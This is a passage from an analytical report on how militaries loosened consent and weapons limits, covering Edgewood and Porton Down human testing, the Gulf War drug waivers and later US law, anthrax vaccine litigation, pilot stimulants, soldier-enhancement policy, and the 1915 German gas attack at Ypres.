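Most of the chemical tests took place at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, the Army's centre for chemical warfare research. Ablard (1975), the Army's general counsel, told a House subcommittee that the drug programme began in response to intelligence reports from the early 1950s. The reports described other governments buying large amounts of possible hallucinogens, and foreign agents caught with syringes for controlling captives. The Army feared that a tasteless, odourless drug could disable much of its deterrent force. It wanted to find a drug that could replace deadlier weapons, see whether drugs could help intelligence work, and develop an antidote.

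Wilson's memorandum authorised human experiments only in connection with defences. That covers testing an antidote, but it does not seem to cover testing a new weapon or an interrogation drug. The Army could have replied that defending against a drug requires knowing what it does to people, so the same test may serve both defensive and offensive purposes. Health.mil's *Edgewood Arsenal Chemical Agent Exposure Studies* (2015), an official fact sheet, describes the studies as meant to ensure that the military could protect its members, which was true of part of the work.

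In 1975, after a presidential commission revealed the death of Frank Olson, an Army employee given LSD at a CIA meeting, Congress and the press began asking questions. James Taylor and William Johnson then investigated for the Army's Inspector General. Theirs is the best account of what happened to the rule, and the Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk* (1993) summarises their findings.

Attempts to narrow the rule began within weeks of Wilson signing it. At a meeting at Edgewood in March 1953, participants recommended that "nonhazardous" tests should not need approval. Their example was an exercise in which men in gas masks walked through a chamber filled with a high concentration of mustard gas, which would be nonhazardous only if every mask worked. Another proposal would have limited the rule to biological tests and exempted chemical and radiological ones. The Army rejected that proposal,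 and its June 1953 order covered all three fields and required the Secretary of the Army to approve every project.

But the order did not define an experiment. Taylor and Johnson called this a "loophole" that permitted "selective compliance". In August 1953 the Army's chemical branch submitted seven projects for approval, including five on nerve agents. It did not submit Operation Top Hat, in which it used its own personnel at Fort McClellan, Alabama, to test ways to decontaminate people exposed to biological agents, mustard gas and nerve gas. The men were not volunteers, and nobody told them about the tests. Officials classed the operation as a "local field exercise" performed in the line of duty, which exempted it from the approval procedure. Armies do have to train people for contaminated battlefields, and a soldier can't refuse every dangerous drill. But the Army ran Top Hat to find out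 whether decontamination methods worked, which is the purpose of an experiment.

Researchers did submit other projects for approval, but described them more and more vaguely. They often asked permission to test a class of drugs without specifying the drug or dose. When the Army began research on mind-altering drugs in 1955, its officials were still approving general types of research. In 1957 researchers tested more potent nerve agents without submitting new protocols, arguing that the tests merely extended projects approved years earlier. Wilson had given service secretaries the power to approve experiments one at a time, but in 1959 Secretary of the Army Wilber Brucker gave blanket approval to all projects using "non-lethal incapacitating agents".

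Taylor and Johnson put much of the blame on secrecy, which covered even the guidelines and so left room for ignorance and disregard. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because they found great inconsistency in policy and practice up to 1975, and the Army had put Wilson's principles into an ordinary regulation, AR 70-25, in 1962. The regulation extended the principles beyond atomic, biological and chemical research, but it left out clinical research. It also exempted hazards that soldiers met in training or other normal duties, much as officials had done for Top Hat. By the time the rule could be read openly, researchers already had a blanket approval and were used to working without case-by-case review.

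### One protocol, on paper and in practice

An early nerve agent project was titled "Retention of Nerve Gas in the Human Respiratory Tract". Under Wilson's memorandum, the approval procedure should have been simple. The researchers would describe the experiment and name the person in charge. The Secretary of the Army would approve both in writing and inform the Secretary of Defense. A researcher would explain the hazards to each volunteer, who would sign a statement of those hazards before a witness. A later experiment with a more dangerous agent would go back to the Secretary of the Army for approval.

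In practice, the proposal did not list the nerve agents that the researchers would use, and officials approved it after a cursory examination. Without the names of the agents, they could not weigh the danger, and a later inspector could not have told from the approval that a particular agent was outside it. The 1957 argument that new tests extended old ones was easy to make when the old approvals were this loose.

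The Inspector General found that soldiers who volunteered often signed a simple all-purpose agreement that gave no details of the experiment or the agent, according to *Review of the U.S. Army's Use of Volunteers in Research Experiments* (1984), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The report quotes the finding that the intent of the consent policy "was diluted and in some cases negated". Edgewood's staff also left the tests out of the volunteers' official medical records.

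The LSD experiments on about 31 Army intelligence personnel between 1958 and 1960 show how researchers can keep the wording of a rule while ignoring its purpose. The planned consent statement, which Ablard described to Congress, promised that researchers would avoid "all unnecessary physical and mental suffering and injury", a phrase Wilson's memorandum had taken from the Nuremberg Code. But under the plans, staff were not to reveal the drug's properties or its possible use in intelligence or, in some tests, when or how the subjects would receive it. At mock receptions, experimenters slipped LSD into the subjects' cocktails.

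The stated reason for not telling subjects what to expect was that knowing would spoil the results. This is a real problem in drug research, and researchers can deal with it by telling people which drugs they might receive and asking them to agree not to know when. Edgewood's planners withheld the information subjects needed to make that choice. The Army concluded that LSD could weaken trained agents' resistance to questioning. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) notes that the Army then used the drug to interrogate ten foreign intelligence agents and an American suspected of stealing classified documents.

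On 21 July 1975 the acting Secretary of the Army, Norman Augustine, suspended all human testing and sent the volunteers back to their regular duties. More than 7,000 soldiers had taken part in the Edgewood tests under an oath of secrecy, according to the American Homefront Project's *Decades After Secret Chemical Tests, Veterans Await Notification and Medical Care* (2018).

### What the Advisory Committee concluded

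President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee in 1994, after journalists identified hospital patients whom government-funded doctors had injected with plutonium. Its 1995 report examined radiation experiments from 1944 to 1974, so its conclusions apply to Edgewood only by analogy. But the committee also searched the whole government's records for rules on consent.

The committee found no official policy from those thirty years that allowed anyone to waive consent for reasons of national security. This counts against the view that limits fall when a leader decides the enemy has left no choice. Fear of the Soviet Union explains why the Army wanted the tests, but officials removed the safeguards through rulings on what counted as an experiment or how general an approval could be. They could make those rulings without weighing consent against the Soviet threat.

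The committee found little evidence of consent rules or practices except in research on healthy subjects. In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors commonly experimented on patients without their knowledge. The government did much better at keeping risks low, especially with radioactive tracers. The Houston study fits the pattern of weaker consent protection for patients, as does later Pentagon-funded research at the University of Cincinnati. Doctors there gave cancer patients total-body radiation between 1960 and 1971 while the military collected data on its effects. The military thus continued to get data from patients after the refusal of 1950 had protected healthy soldiers.

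Operation Whitecoat shows that the Army could run a consent system when it wanted to. Between 1954 and 1973, about 2,300 soldiers served as possible subjects for experiments with infectious diseases. Most were Seventh-day Adventists who would not carry weapons. Staff briefed them on each study, and some men declined particular studies without punishment. They were under some pressure to consent, since a man who left the programme might go to Vietnam as a medic. But their church knew about the programme and supported it, so an organisation outside the Army had a reason to care how the Army treated its members. Edgewood's volunteers came from ordinary units and had no outside organisation with a similar interest in their treatment.

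The committee also found that officials had often kept experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. The Army's handling of Harold Blauer's death is an example. Blauer, a psychiatric patient in New York, died in January 1953 after doctors working under an Army contract gave him a mescaline derivative. His family settled with the state of New York for $18,000 in 1955. The Army secretly paid half, ACHRE notes, and the family did not learn of its involvement. Officials feared publicity would endanger the research. The Army did not disclose its role until August 1975, so for twenty years the people who might have cited the death as a reason to tighten the rules did not know the Army was involved.

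### Porton Down and the death of Ronald Maddison

Britain ran similar tests at Porton Down, its chemical warfare research centre in Wiltshire. On 6 May 1953, ten weeks after Wilson signed his memorandum, scientists there put a nerve agent on the arm of Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old member of the Royal Air Force, and he died within the hour. Volunteers received a little money and some leave. Several later said they had thought they were helping to find a cure for the common cold.

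A coroner held the inquest in secret and recorded death by misadventure. The government suspended the nerve agent tests, consulted outside scientists and let Porton resume the following year with a much lower limit on the dose. This limit was cruder than Wilson's memorandum and did nothing to improve consent. Its one advantage was that a maximum dose is difficult to reinterpret. A scientist can argue that a new test is an extension of an old one more easily than that a dose above the limit complies with it.

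The secrecy lasted even longer than in the United States. Former volunteers pressed for an investigation, and the police opened one in 1999. In 2004, the jury at a second inquest found that Maddison had been unlawfully killed. The Ministry of Defence challenged the verdict, then agreed in 2006 that it could stand on the ground of gross negligence, which left the question of his consent unsettled. In 2008 the ministry paid £3 million to 360 other veterans without admitting liability.

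Unlike the Edgewood volunteers, test subjects in Britain had a coroner with a duty to examine suspicious deaths. The 1953 inquest achieved little because the hearing was closed and the government supplied most of the evidence. A later inquest, held in public with a jury, reached the opposite result.

### The laws that followed

Congress and successive presidents responded to these and other scandals with rules that anyone could read.

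| Year | Rule | What it changed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | National Research Act and health department regulations | Required review boards for research the department funded | Did not bind the Pentagon |
| 1976 | President Ford's Executive Order 11905 | Required written, witnessed consent for drug experiments by intelligence agencies | A president could revoke it |
| 1977 | Statute on chemical and biological testing | Made the Pentagon report tests on people to Congress and warn local officials before tests on civilians | Required notice to officials, not subjects' consent |
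| 1984 | 10 U.S.C. 980 | Barred Pentagon spending on research without informed consent in advance | Applied only to an "experimental subject" |
| 1991 | The Common Rule | Gave the Pentagon and other agencies one standard for consent and review boards | Let agency heads waive parts of it |
| 1997 | 50 U.S.C. 1520a, replacing the 1977 law | Banned chemical and biological tests on people, with exceptions that require their consent | Excepted medical research, protective work and riot control |

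The 1984 statute is the clearest case of codification. It made the consent requirement permanent, after Congress had attached similar conditions to yearly defence budgets since the early 1970s. A Secretary of the Army could no longer do what Brucker did in 1959, because the spending would be illegal without consent. Congress later loosened the statute slightly, and since 2001 the Secretary of Defense has been able to waive consent for a particular project if it would help develop a medical product the armed forces need and might directly benefit the subject.

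The Army also changed how it reviewed experiments. In 1974 it set up an office to apply one ethical standard to its human research, and by 1984 two committees usually examined each proposal. At least one member of the higher committee had to come from outside the Army, which made review slightly more independent. GAO checked the files of 50 experiments and found minutes showing that the reviews had taken place. It also read the written explanations for volunteers in 104 experiments, and all of them identified any substance the volunteer would receive. GAO looked only at paperwork and did not establish what researchers told people, but the same kind of paperwork had been missing or nearly empty at Edgewood.

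The courts gave injured soldiers less help. James Stanley, an Army sergeant, volunteered in 1958 to test protective equipment at Edgewood and unknowingly drank LSD. He learned the truth in 1975 and sued. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled against him five to four, under a 1950 doctrine that bars service members from suing over injuries connected with their service. Major Roberts, the reservist, had been able to sue over his retirement pay, but Stanley could not recover damages for a much greater loss. The four dissenting justices cited the Nuremberg Code, as ACHRE points out.

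Veterans later had more success with a claim that did not ask for money. Triplett (2016) reports that an appeals court ordered the Army to give test veterans information about the experiments and access to health care. But incomplete records still made disability benefits hard to get. By August 2009 the Pentagon had sent the Department of Veterans Affairs 12,767 names from chemical and biological tests, many without enough detail to find the person. To get benefits, a veteran had to show an event in service and a medical link to a present illness, which was difficult when nobody had recorded the exposure. The department had granted two of the 86 such claims decided by January 2010, according to figures in the Vietnam Veterans of America's *Excerpts of Record in Support of Appellants’ Opening Brief* (2014).

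The new laws also left some room for the argument behind Top Hat, because most of them protect people in experiments, and someone has to decide what counts as one. When the Pentagon wanted to give unapproved drugs to troops facing Iraq in 1990, it argued that this would be treatment, not research, and obtained a waiver of consent.

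## Drugs and enhancement for soldiers

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American troops deployed to Saudi Arabia, where they faced an army that had already used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds. The Pentagon wanted to give the troops pyridostigmine bromide, a tablet taken before an attack to improve their chances of surviving the nerve agent soman, and botulinum toxoid, a vaccine against the toxin that causes botulism. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the civilian agency that licenses medicines, had approved neither for these uses, and giving an unapproved drug generally required the recipient's informed consent.

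Iraq's record made the first premise of the adversary-advantage claim unusually strong. The third premise, that letting soldiers refuse the drugs would leave the troops unprotected, was weaker, because most soldiers might have accepted the drugs if asked.

### How the Pentagon obtained the Gulf War waiver

The fullest history is a RAND study, Rettig's *Military Use of Drugs Not Yet Approved by the FDA* (1999). Its chapter *The History of the Interim Rule* describes how Pentagon lawyers dealt with 10 U.S.C. 980, the statute that bars spending on research without consent. They argued that the statute didn't apply because the troops would be receiving treatment, an argument this report classes as an exemption. They said Congress had been thinking of scandals such as the Alabama syphilis experiments, and they cited a 1983 Pentagon directive that defined research as a systematic investigation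 meant to produce general knowledge.

The FDA's consent rule covered unapproved drugs even when doctors used them as treatment, so the Pentagon also needed a waiver. The existing exception didn't cover healthy soldiers, because it was for patients who were physically or mentally unable to consent, when there was no time to ask a legal representative.

The Pentagon went to the FDA instead of claiming that drug law was never meant for battlefields and writing its own rule. Rettig suggests that it did so partly because it wanted a civilian agency to ratify the decision. In October 1990 Enrique Mendez, the assistant secretary for health affairs, wrote that "military combat is different". He argued that if a soldier refused the drug, a commander could not excuse him from the mission and could not decently send him into danger unprotected. Mendez proposed that the FDA decide each case, to ensure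 "an objective review outside of military channels".

The FDA issued the regulation, known as Rule 23(d), on 21 December. It let the agency's commissioner waive consent on these conditions:

- The Pentagon had to ask in writing, for a specific operation involving combat or the immediate threat of it.
- A review board had to approve the use of the drug without consent.
- There had to be no satisfactory alternative, and withholding the drug had to be against the soldiers' best interests.
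- The waiver ended after a year, or earlier if the operation ended, though the Pentagon could ask for renewal.

The Pentagon applied a week later and had both waivers by 8 January 1991, nine days before the air war began. FDA reviewers noticed that Army manuals implied that human studies had proved the tablets effective. The evidence came only from animals, because it would have been unethical to expose people to nerve gas to test the tablets. The Pentagon then corrected its information sheet.

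The review board was a weaker check. The FDA notice *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999), published after the war, disclosed that one military board had recommended giving the botulinum vaccine only with consent. A different military board then approved its use without consent, and it is unclear whether the second board knew of the first board's conclusion.

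### Doe v. Sullivan

A serviceman in Saudi Arabia sued on 11 January under the name John Doe. Judge Stanley Harris dismissed the case within three weeks, calling the use of the drugs a military decision that courts should not review. He added that Doe would have lost anyway, because "the primary purpose of administering the drugs is military, not scientific," and collecting data on how well they worked did not turn their use into research.

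Harris's distinction is more convincing here than it was for Operation Top Hat, when the Army called a test of decontamination methods a field exercise. In 1991 the Pentagon mainly wanted its troops to survive a gas attack. But a drug meant as treatment can still be unproven, and the soldier who takes it runs the same risk whatever the purpose.

The D.C. Circuit ruled in *Doe v. Sullivan* in July 1991, after the war. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg held that courts could review the rule because a civilian agency had made it, but she upheld it. Clarence Thomas dissented on the ground that the case was moot. The government had argued that the issue was unlikely to return, since the war with Iraq was the only time in nearly 30 years that the Pentagon had found such a waiver necessary. Ginsburg replied that chemical weapons were spreading. She also noted that neither agency had to publish a request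 or a waiver, so soldiers might have no chance to sue before they received a drug.

### What the troops received and what the records left out

More than 250,000 service members used the tablets, taking one every eight hours when their unit commander ordered it. The daily dose was 10 to 15% of the usual dose for the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. In one Army corps that told 41,650 soldiers to take them, about half reported side effects, mostly tolerable, and soldiers made 483 related visits to aid stations or clinics. Medics gave about 8,000 doses of the botulinum vaccine. About 150,000 troops also received an anthrax vaccine, which was already licensed and needed no waiver.

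Commanders in the Gulf made the botulinum vaccine voluntary because there was far too little for everyone. General Robert Belihar, the theatre's chief surgeon, later asked "why make it mandatory" if there wasn't enough to go round. The Pentagon had obtained a waiver on the ground that consent was not feasible, but its commanders then left the choice to the soldiers. This counts heavily against the third premise for that drug, but it doesn't show that commanders could have run a proper consent system in a war. The FDA found no signed forms and concluded that medics had not routinely obtained informed consent.

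Making the tablets compulsory may not have achieved much either. Soldiers took them without supervision, and the FDA found that some took the wrong amount or ignored the order, which it blamed on poor information. The agency had granted the waiver largely because the Pentagon promised to tell everyone about the drug, but the information sheet did not reach the troops as promised, and the packets lacked the required label.

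Nobody reliably recorded who took the tablets. Some vaccination cards listed only "vaccine A" or "vaccine B". Belihar explained that the pattern of vaccinations was secret because it might reveal how commanders planned to use each unit. A presidential committee on Gulf War illnesses later saw little chance of establishing who had received what.

When veterans fell ill after the war, these gaps made the cause harder to find. *White House Sets Rules for Use of Investigational Drugs* (DVIDS, 1999), an article from the Pentagon's news service, describes a review that could not rule out the tablets as a cause. The magazine *The Scientist* reported that there was too little evidence to link long-term illness to particular drugs or vaccines, largely because few exposure data existed. The advocacy group Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented Doe, also alleged that the tablets could weaken the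 antidotes for two other nerve agents, sarin and VX. If so, whether a soldier was better off taking the tablets depended on which gas the Iraqis used, and the troops did not learn of that possibility.

Rettig nevertheless defends the policy in his chapter on ethics, which is on the Pentagon's Gulf War website, GulfLINK. He argues that a military has to protect individuals, their units and its ability to fight, and that this justifies waiving consent for treatment. The argument is strongest when a drug plainly works, because a gassed soldier also endangers the people who depend on him, and weaker when researchers have inferred its benefit from tests on monkeys.

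### Congress moves the decision to the president

The "interim" rule stayed in force for almost nine years. When the FDA sought public comment on it in 1997, 119 of the 134 comments called for its repeal, and the Pentagon was one of only two respondents that wanted to keep it unchanged. In October 1998 Congress amended 10 U.S.C. 1107 so that only the president could waive consent for troops in a particular operation. The president had to find in writing that obtaining consent was not feasible, was against the soldier's best interests, or was not in the interests of national security.

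The FDA then revoked Rule 23(d) and wrote stricter standards. The review board had to include at least three members from outside the federal government. The Secretary of Defense had to certify that each soldier would get a written information sheet and that records could track each dose from supplier to recipient. President Clinton's Executive Order 13139 (govinfo) limited each waiver to a year and required a public notice, subject to secrecy rules. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 1107* makes the Secretary responsible for accurate medical records. Congress and the FDA had responded to almost every failure of 1991, but they kept the exception. Sue Bailey, the Pentagon's senior health official, told DVIDS that she wouldn't hesitate to use other experimental drugs in the future.

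### The anthrax injunctions

The anthrax vaccine became the main test of the new law. The Pentagon had made the shots compulsory in the late 1990s. Salon (2003) reported that by December 2003 hundreds of service members had refused them and faced courts-martial, and thousands had left the military over the programme. The legal question was whether the vaccine's licence covered inhaled anthrax, the form expected in an attack, or only anthrax of the skin.

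Six people sued over the US military's compulsory anthrax vaccinations, and on 22 December 2003 Judge Emmet Sullivan halted them. CIDRAP's *Judge orders DoD to stop requiring anthrax shots* (2003) reports that he wrote that soldiers should not serve as "guinea pigs for experimental drugs". Within days the FDA published a rule declaring the vaccine safe and effective against inhaled anthrax. Sullivan called the timing "arguably highly suspicious" but suspended the injunction (*Doe v. Rumsfeld*, US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2004). In October 2004 he set the rule aside and sent the matter back to the FDA. He ruled in *John Doe #1 v. Donald H. Rumsfeld* (2004) that the vaccination programme was illegal without the recipients' consent or a presidential waiver.

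The Pentagon turned to the health department. The Project BioShield Act, passed earlier in 2004, let the FDA authorise products without ordinary approval in a declared emergency. According to CIDRAP's *Judge OKs optional anthrax shots for troops*, the health secretary granted an emergency authorisation in January 2005 on condition that the shots be optional. The Pentagon asked Sullivan to recognise the authorisation as a third legal basis for giving the shots, besides consent and a waiver, and he changed the injunction in April.

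The Defense Department also appealed the injunction, arguing that the judge had overridden the FDA's scientific judgment and was endangering "countless" personnel for the sake of six plaintiffs, according to CIDRAP's *DoD appeals judge's ban on mandatory anthrax shots* (2005). The D.C. Circuit (2006) found the appeal moot without deciding who was right, because Sullivan's order applied only until the FDA classified the vaccine as safe and effective for its intended use, and the agency had since done so.

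The soldiers in this case did much better than James Stanley, whose claim over secret LSD tests the Supreme Court had rejected in 1987. They asked a judge to enforce a statute against a continuing programme rather than award damages, and for more than a year the Pentagon could not force anyone to take the vaccine. But the restriction ended when the FDA, which is also part of the executive branch, changed the vaccine's legal status. Ending it may have been right if the evidence supported the vaccine, since soldiers have no general right to refuse a licensed one. But because the Pentagon's power to require a vaccine depends on its legal status, the Pentagon has a strong interest in how the FDA classifies a product.

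### Did the exception shrink or become permanent?

| Route | Who can override a soldier's refusal | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 23(d), 1990 | FDA commissioner, at the Pentagon's request | Consent not feasible in combat, no alternative, drug in the soldiers' best interests |
| Section 1107, as amended in 1998 | The president | Consent not feasible, against the soldier's interests, or against national security |
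| Section 1107, current text | The president | National security |
| Section 1107a, emergency authorisation | The president | National security |
| Full FDA approval | The chain of command, by ordinary order | None needed |

The exception has become permanent, though a president must take personal responsibility for using it. Before 1990, FDA rules provided no way to waive a healthy soldier's consent to an unapproved drug, but there are now two ways, both in statute. A waiver under section 1107 also requires notice to Congress, so it is politically harder for a president to use than Rule 23(d) was for an assistant secretary.

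In other ways the exception has widened. The current text of section 1107, which FindLaw reproduces, no longer includes the first two grounds from 1998, to which Congress had tied the FDA's standards. The only ground left is national security, and the FDA pointed out in 1999 that the statute set no standards for a finding on that basis. A president therefore has more discretion.

Emergency authorisation loosens other safeguards. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §1107a* explains that when the health department authorises a product because the Pentagon has determined that there is a military emergency, most of section 1107 doesn't apply to it, including the duty to keep accurate medical records, which Congress wrote with the Gulf War in mind. The FDA can attach its own conditions to each authorisation, so soldiers may still be protected, but that depends on what officials decide each time. Civilian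 employees and contractors who accompany the troops always keep their right to refuse, under a standing Department of Defense instruction.

### How amphetamines became fatigue management

Parts of the US Air Force had let pilots take dextroamphetamine, a stimulant known as the "go pill", since 1960. In March 1991, just after the Gulf War, the Air Force chief of staff ended the practice. The Air Force later said it had stopped because combat was over. Flight surgeons had also found some pilots taking more than the permitted dose and using the pills routinely when they flew.

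The best evidence on wartime use is an anonymous survey of fighter pilots, summarised in a declassified Air Force paper on GulfLINK (1996). About 43% of the forms were returned, 464 in all. Of those who replied, 57% had used the pills during the fighting, and the share ranged from 3% to 96% across units. Units that flew long combat patrols used them most. Some later reports overstated how common this was. *Navy: No to "Go Pills"*, for example, an article on Military.com, stated that 58% of Air Force pilots took them occasionally, but that figure applies only to pilots who used them at all. Occasional users were therefore about a third of the respondents, and routine users about a tenth.

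The Air Force brought amphetamines back in 1996 under stricter rules. It justified them mainly by pointing to long missions and tired crews, and made little use of claims about what enemy pilots were taking. *The use of amphetamines in U.S. Air Force tactical operations* (1995), a paper on pilots' use of the drug in the Gulf, opens with the need for air support around the clock. Military guidance called the pills "anti-fatigue medication" and treated them as part of fatigue management, along with sleep and scheduling.

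The "fatigue management" label is partly fair. A 10-milligram dose that keeps an exhausted pilot awake on the flight home is closer to a safety measure than to creating a super-soldier, and an Air Force doctor in Europe told Stars and Stripes that pilots there almost never used the pills in day-to-day flying. But the label also makes the drug harder to object to. People who would question whether the Air Force should enhance its pilots are led to ask about dose and timing instead, which flight surgeons can settle, and they may overlook the planners who scheduled such long missions.

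Pilots signed a consent form before using the drug. It described the pills as voluntary but warned that a commander, on a flight surgeon's advice, could find a pilot who declined them unfit for a particular mission. That is a heavy penalty for someone whose career depends on flying, but it is also a defensible safety rule, since a pilot too tired to fly without the drug perhaps shouldn't fly. The form may also have had a legal use. Section 1107 covers drugs "unapproved for their applied use", and dextroamphetamine was approved for conditions such as narcolepsy, not for tired pilots. If the pills had been compulsory, the Air Force might have needed a presidential waiver.

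On 17 April 2002, an American F-16 pilot mistook Canadian soldiers training at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar, Afghanistan, for enemy fighters and dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb on them, killing four and wounding eight (Go Flight Medicine, *Tarnak Farm*, 2014). The two pilots in the formation argued that stimulant "go pills" had contributed, while Air Force investigators blamed poor flight discipline. Both sides had an interest in their explanation, since the pilots faced charges and the Air Force had issued the pills.

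We can't tell from one bombing whether amphetamines were to blame. Pilots take them when they are already tired, so an error after a pill may come from the drug, from the fatigue or from neither. The survey adds little evidence on this because it recorded pilots' own opinions, fewer than half of the pilots replied, and it had no comparison group of equally tired pilots who took no pills. The Air Force said it had no documentation of any pilot harmed by amphetamines in the Gulf War, but some users exceeded the dose and the main source was an anonymous survey, so harm could easily have gone unrecorded.

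According to the same Military.com article, Navy pilots had used the pills only three times in the two years they had been allowed to, and the Navy was tightening its controls further. The comparison is imperfect because Navy missions may have been shorter, but the low use suggests that the need for the drug depended partly on how a service organised its flying.

### France draws some lines

Stimulants wear off within a day, but the effects of implants and genetic changes may last longer. France's armed forces ministry asked the Defence Ethics Committee, a group of 18 civilians and officers, to consider such methods, and published its conclusions in December 2020. The committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) begins with the point that weapons, training and medicine have long augmented soldiers in a broad sense. It then covers newer methods, which include drugs that would strengthen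 a prisoner's mental resilience and implants that connect a soldier to weapons, according to CNN's *French army gets ethical go-ahead for bionic soldiers* (2020).

The committee permitted research, partly so that France could keep its "operational superiority". But according to OODA Loop, a security news site, it rejected changes that would affect a soldier's sense of humanity or control over the use of force. These limits also protect prisoners and civilians, because a soldier who can no longer hold back is a danger to them.

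The opinion is easy to revise. Florence Parly, then the defence minister, described it as open to regular reassessment, IFLScience reported. She said that France was not developing "invasive" augmentations, meaning those that cross the body's surface, but she did not rule them out. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, a member of the committee, told Philosophie Magazine (2021) that it had deliberately left out exoskeletons because equipment worn outside the body raised no special ethical problem at present, though this could change if exoskeletons were connected to other devices. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means that a developer who keeps a device outside the skin doesn't have to satisfy the committee's principles.

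Britain and Germany treated enhancement as a planning problem. Their defence planners had worked together on it since 2019, and in 2021 they published the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation*, which offers a conceptual model and a basis for further research. It discusses ethics at length but sets no prohibitions like the French ones. It also suggests that national interest, more than explicit ethical argument, may decide whether countries augment their people, since those that hold back could lose security and influence to those that don't. The paper therefore raised the prospect of an adversary's advantage before any particular adversary had gained one.

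### Is China building enhanced soldiers?

On 3 December 2020, a day before the French ministry presented its opinion, *The Wall Street Journal* published an article by John Ratcliffe, then the US Director of National Intelligence. He wrote that, according to US intelligence, China had conducted tests on its own troops to try to enhance them biologically. "There are no ethical boundaries to Beijing's pursuit of power," he added.

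Ratcliffe gave no evidence for his claim, according to Snopes' *Is China Genetically Engineering ‘Super Soldiers’?*, and the CIA did not answer requests for more information, according to OODA Loop. The year before, two American scholars had studied the Chinese military's interest in biotechnology, including gene editing. That interest is some evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that anyone has altered a soldier. The same goes for civilian laboratory work, where finding a promising gene is still very far from producing a useful soldier. Evrim Ağacı, a Turkish popular science site, ran a headline suggesting that Chinese researchers might be seeking "super soldiers" with genes from tardigrades, tiny animals known for surviving extreme conditions.

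Ratcliffe may have had secret intelligence that justified his statement. Accusations made without public proof can be true, as they were about the Soviet germ weapons programme. But his wording would fit a wide range of activities. For example, the US Air Force tested dextroamphetamine on its fighter crews on the ground before letting them use it in the air, and a hostile official could describe that as human testing for biologically enhanced soldiers. Ratcliffe also did not say that any Chinese method worked, or that American consent rules kept the United States from matching it.

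The remark about ethical boundaries was also too sweeping, since China's legislature set one later that month by making it a crime to implant gene-edited human embryos. The law doesn't cover drugs or implants for adult soldiers, and outsiders can't easily tell how it affects military research.

Russian writers make the same claim about the United States. In June 2026 the nationalist newspaper *Zavtra* published Зеленцов (2026), *Ахилл XXI века* ("Achilles of the 21st century"), which describes decades of Pentagon research into soldiers who would be almost impossible to kill and cites projects with names such as "Metabolically Dominant Soldier". The article shows how easily people in another country can treat openly named American research as evidence of a race, though as an opinion piece it is no guide to Russian policy.

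### Positions in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 the Pentagon began a year-long effort to unify the services' approach to what it calls "Total Force Fitness", and demanded their data on human performance, according to Seck (2026), *Pentagon demands human performance data from services in fitness overhaul*. By October it had a new directorate for "warfighter optimization" and had announced a federal advisory committee on troops' performance and health, according to Kime (2026), *Pentagon creates advisory council on human performance, health*. "Optimization", like "fatigue management", could cover anything from better sleep to new drugs. The advisory committee may provide some outside scrutiny, but it can't veto a programme.

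European work in the same period has come mostly from researchers, some of them inside defence ministries. Casey, Pattyn and colleagues (2025), in *Human augmentation to deliver an enhanced and resilient people capability for Defence*, bring together British, Belgian and Dutch specialists, and their title presents augmentation as support for personnel. Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, asked serving personnel about nine proposed non-binding principles, including necessity, informed consent, privacy and continuing review. They suggested refinements after nine focus groups and a survey with 43 participants. The sample was small, but they consulted the people who would receive the treatments, which the Pentagon did not do before the Gulf War.

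France's published limits therefore remain unusual, though they are weaker than a statute. A French minister could drop them at any time, but journalists could compare the new policy with the old text and ask why it had changed. American law is stronger on consent but narrower in scope. Sections 980 and 1107 govern experiments and unapproved drugs, and neither limits how far the military may alter a soldier who agrees, or who receives a product the FDA has fully approved.

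## Chemical agents, narrow definitions and claims of retaliation

Limits on chemical weapons mostly protect enemy soldiers. Opponents of the anthrax vaccine asked an American judge for an injunction. Enemy soldiers can't do that, but their army can use gas in return. Governments have loosened these limits mainly by reading the wording narrowly to create an exemption and by saying that the other side broke them first, and Germany did both in 1915.

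### Cylinders at Ypres

At a peace conference in The Hague in July 1899, Germany, France, Russia and other countries agreed to the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, promising not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The weapon they were trying to ban did not exist yet, and they defined it too narrowly. Schmidt's chapter in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (2017) lists three gaps: irritants, gas released without a projectile, and gas shells that also scattered shrapnel. The declaration also stopped binding the parties to a war once a country outside the agreement joined either side. The United States had refused to sign, so the promise lapsed at the latest when the Americans entered the First World War in April 1917.

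The same conference adopted a convention on land warfare that banned "poison or poisoned arms". This ban did not mention projectiles, so it should have been harder to get round. But Vec, a legal historian writing in the same book, finds that lawyers before 1915 generally took it to mean poisoned wells, food and blades. The French professor Frantz Despagnet compared poisoning the air with poisoning water, but few others considered gas.

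On 22 April 1915 German troops opened cylinders in their trenches north of Ypres, in Belgium, and let about 150 tonnes of chlorine drift towards the French lines. The German army considered this lawful because a cylinder is not a projectile. Days later the German newspaper *Kölnische Zeitung* described the gas as "smoke clouds" and called its release "an extraordinarily mild method of war". German scholars of international law, who might have tested the legal argument, said almost nothing.

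Germany also claimed that the enemy had used gas first. Five days before the attack, a German communiqué falsely accused the British of using asphyxiating gas near Ypres. The French army had, however, used rifle grenades filled with tear gas since August 1914, as 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* describes, though they hardly worked. Germany had fired its own irritant shells at the British in October 1914 and at the Russians in January 1915. So the French were first only if tear gas and chlorine count as the same kind of weapon, and in that case Germany had already retaliated with gas months before Ypres.

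Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the German General Staff, made the decision. The historian Jones notes that two senior commanders objected. One of them, Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, thought the weapon was distasteful. He also thought it was a mistake, because he expected the enemy to copy it and the wind on the Western Front blew more often towards the Germans than away from them. Rupprecht was challenging the fourth premise of the adversary-advantage claim, and he was right. General Berthold von Deimling, whose corps took part in the attack, later wrote that war is self-defence that knows no rules.

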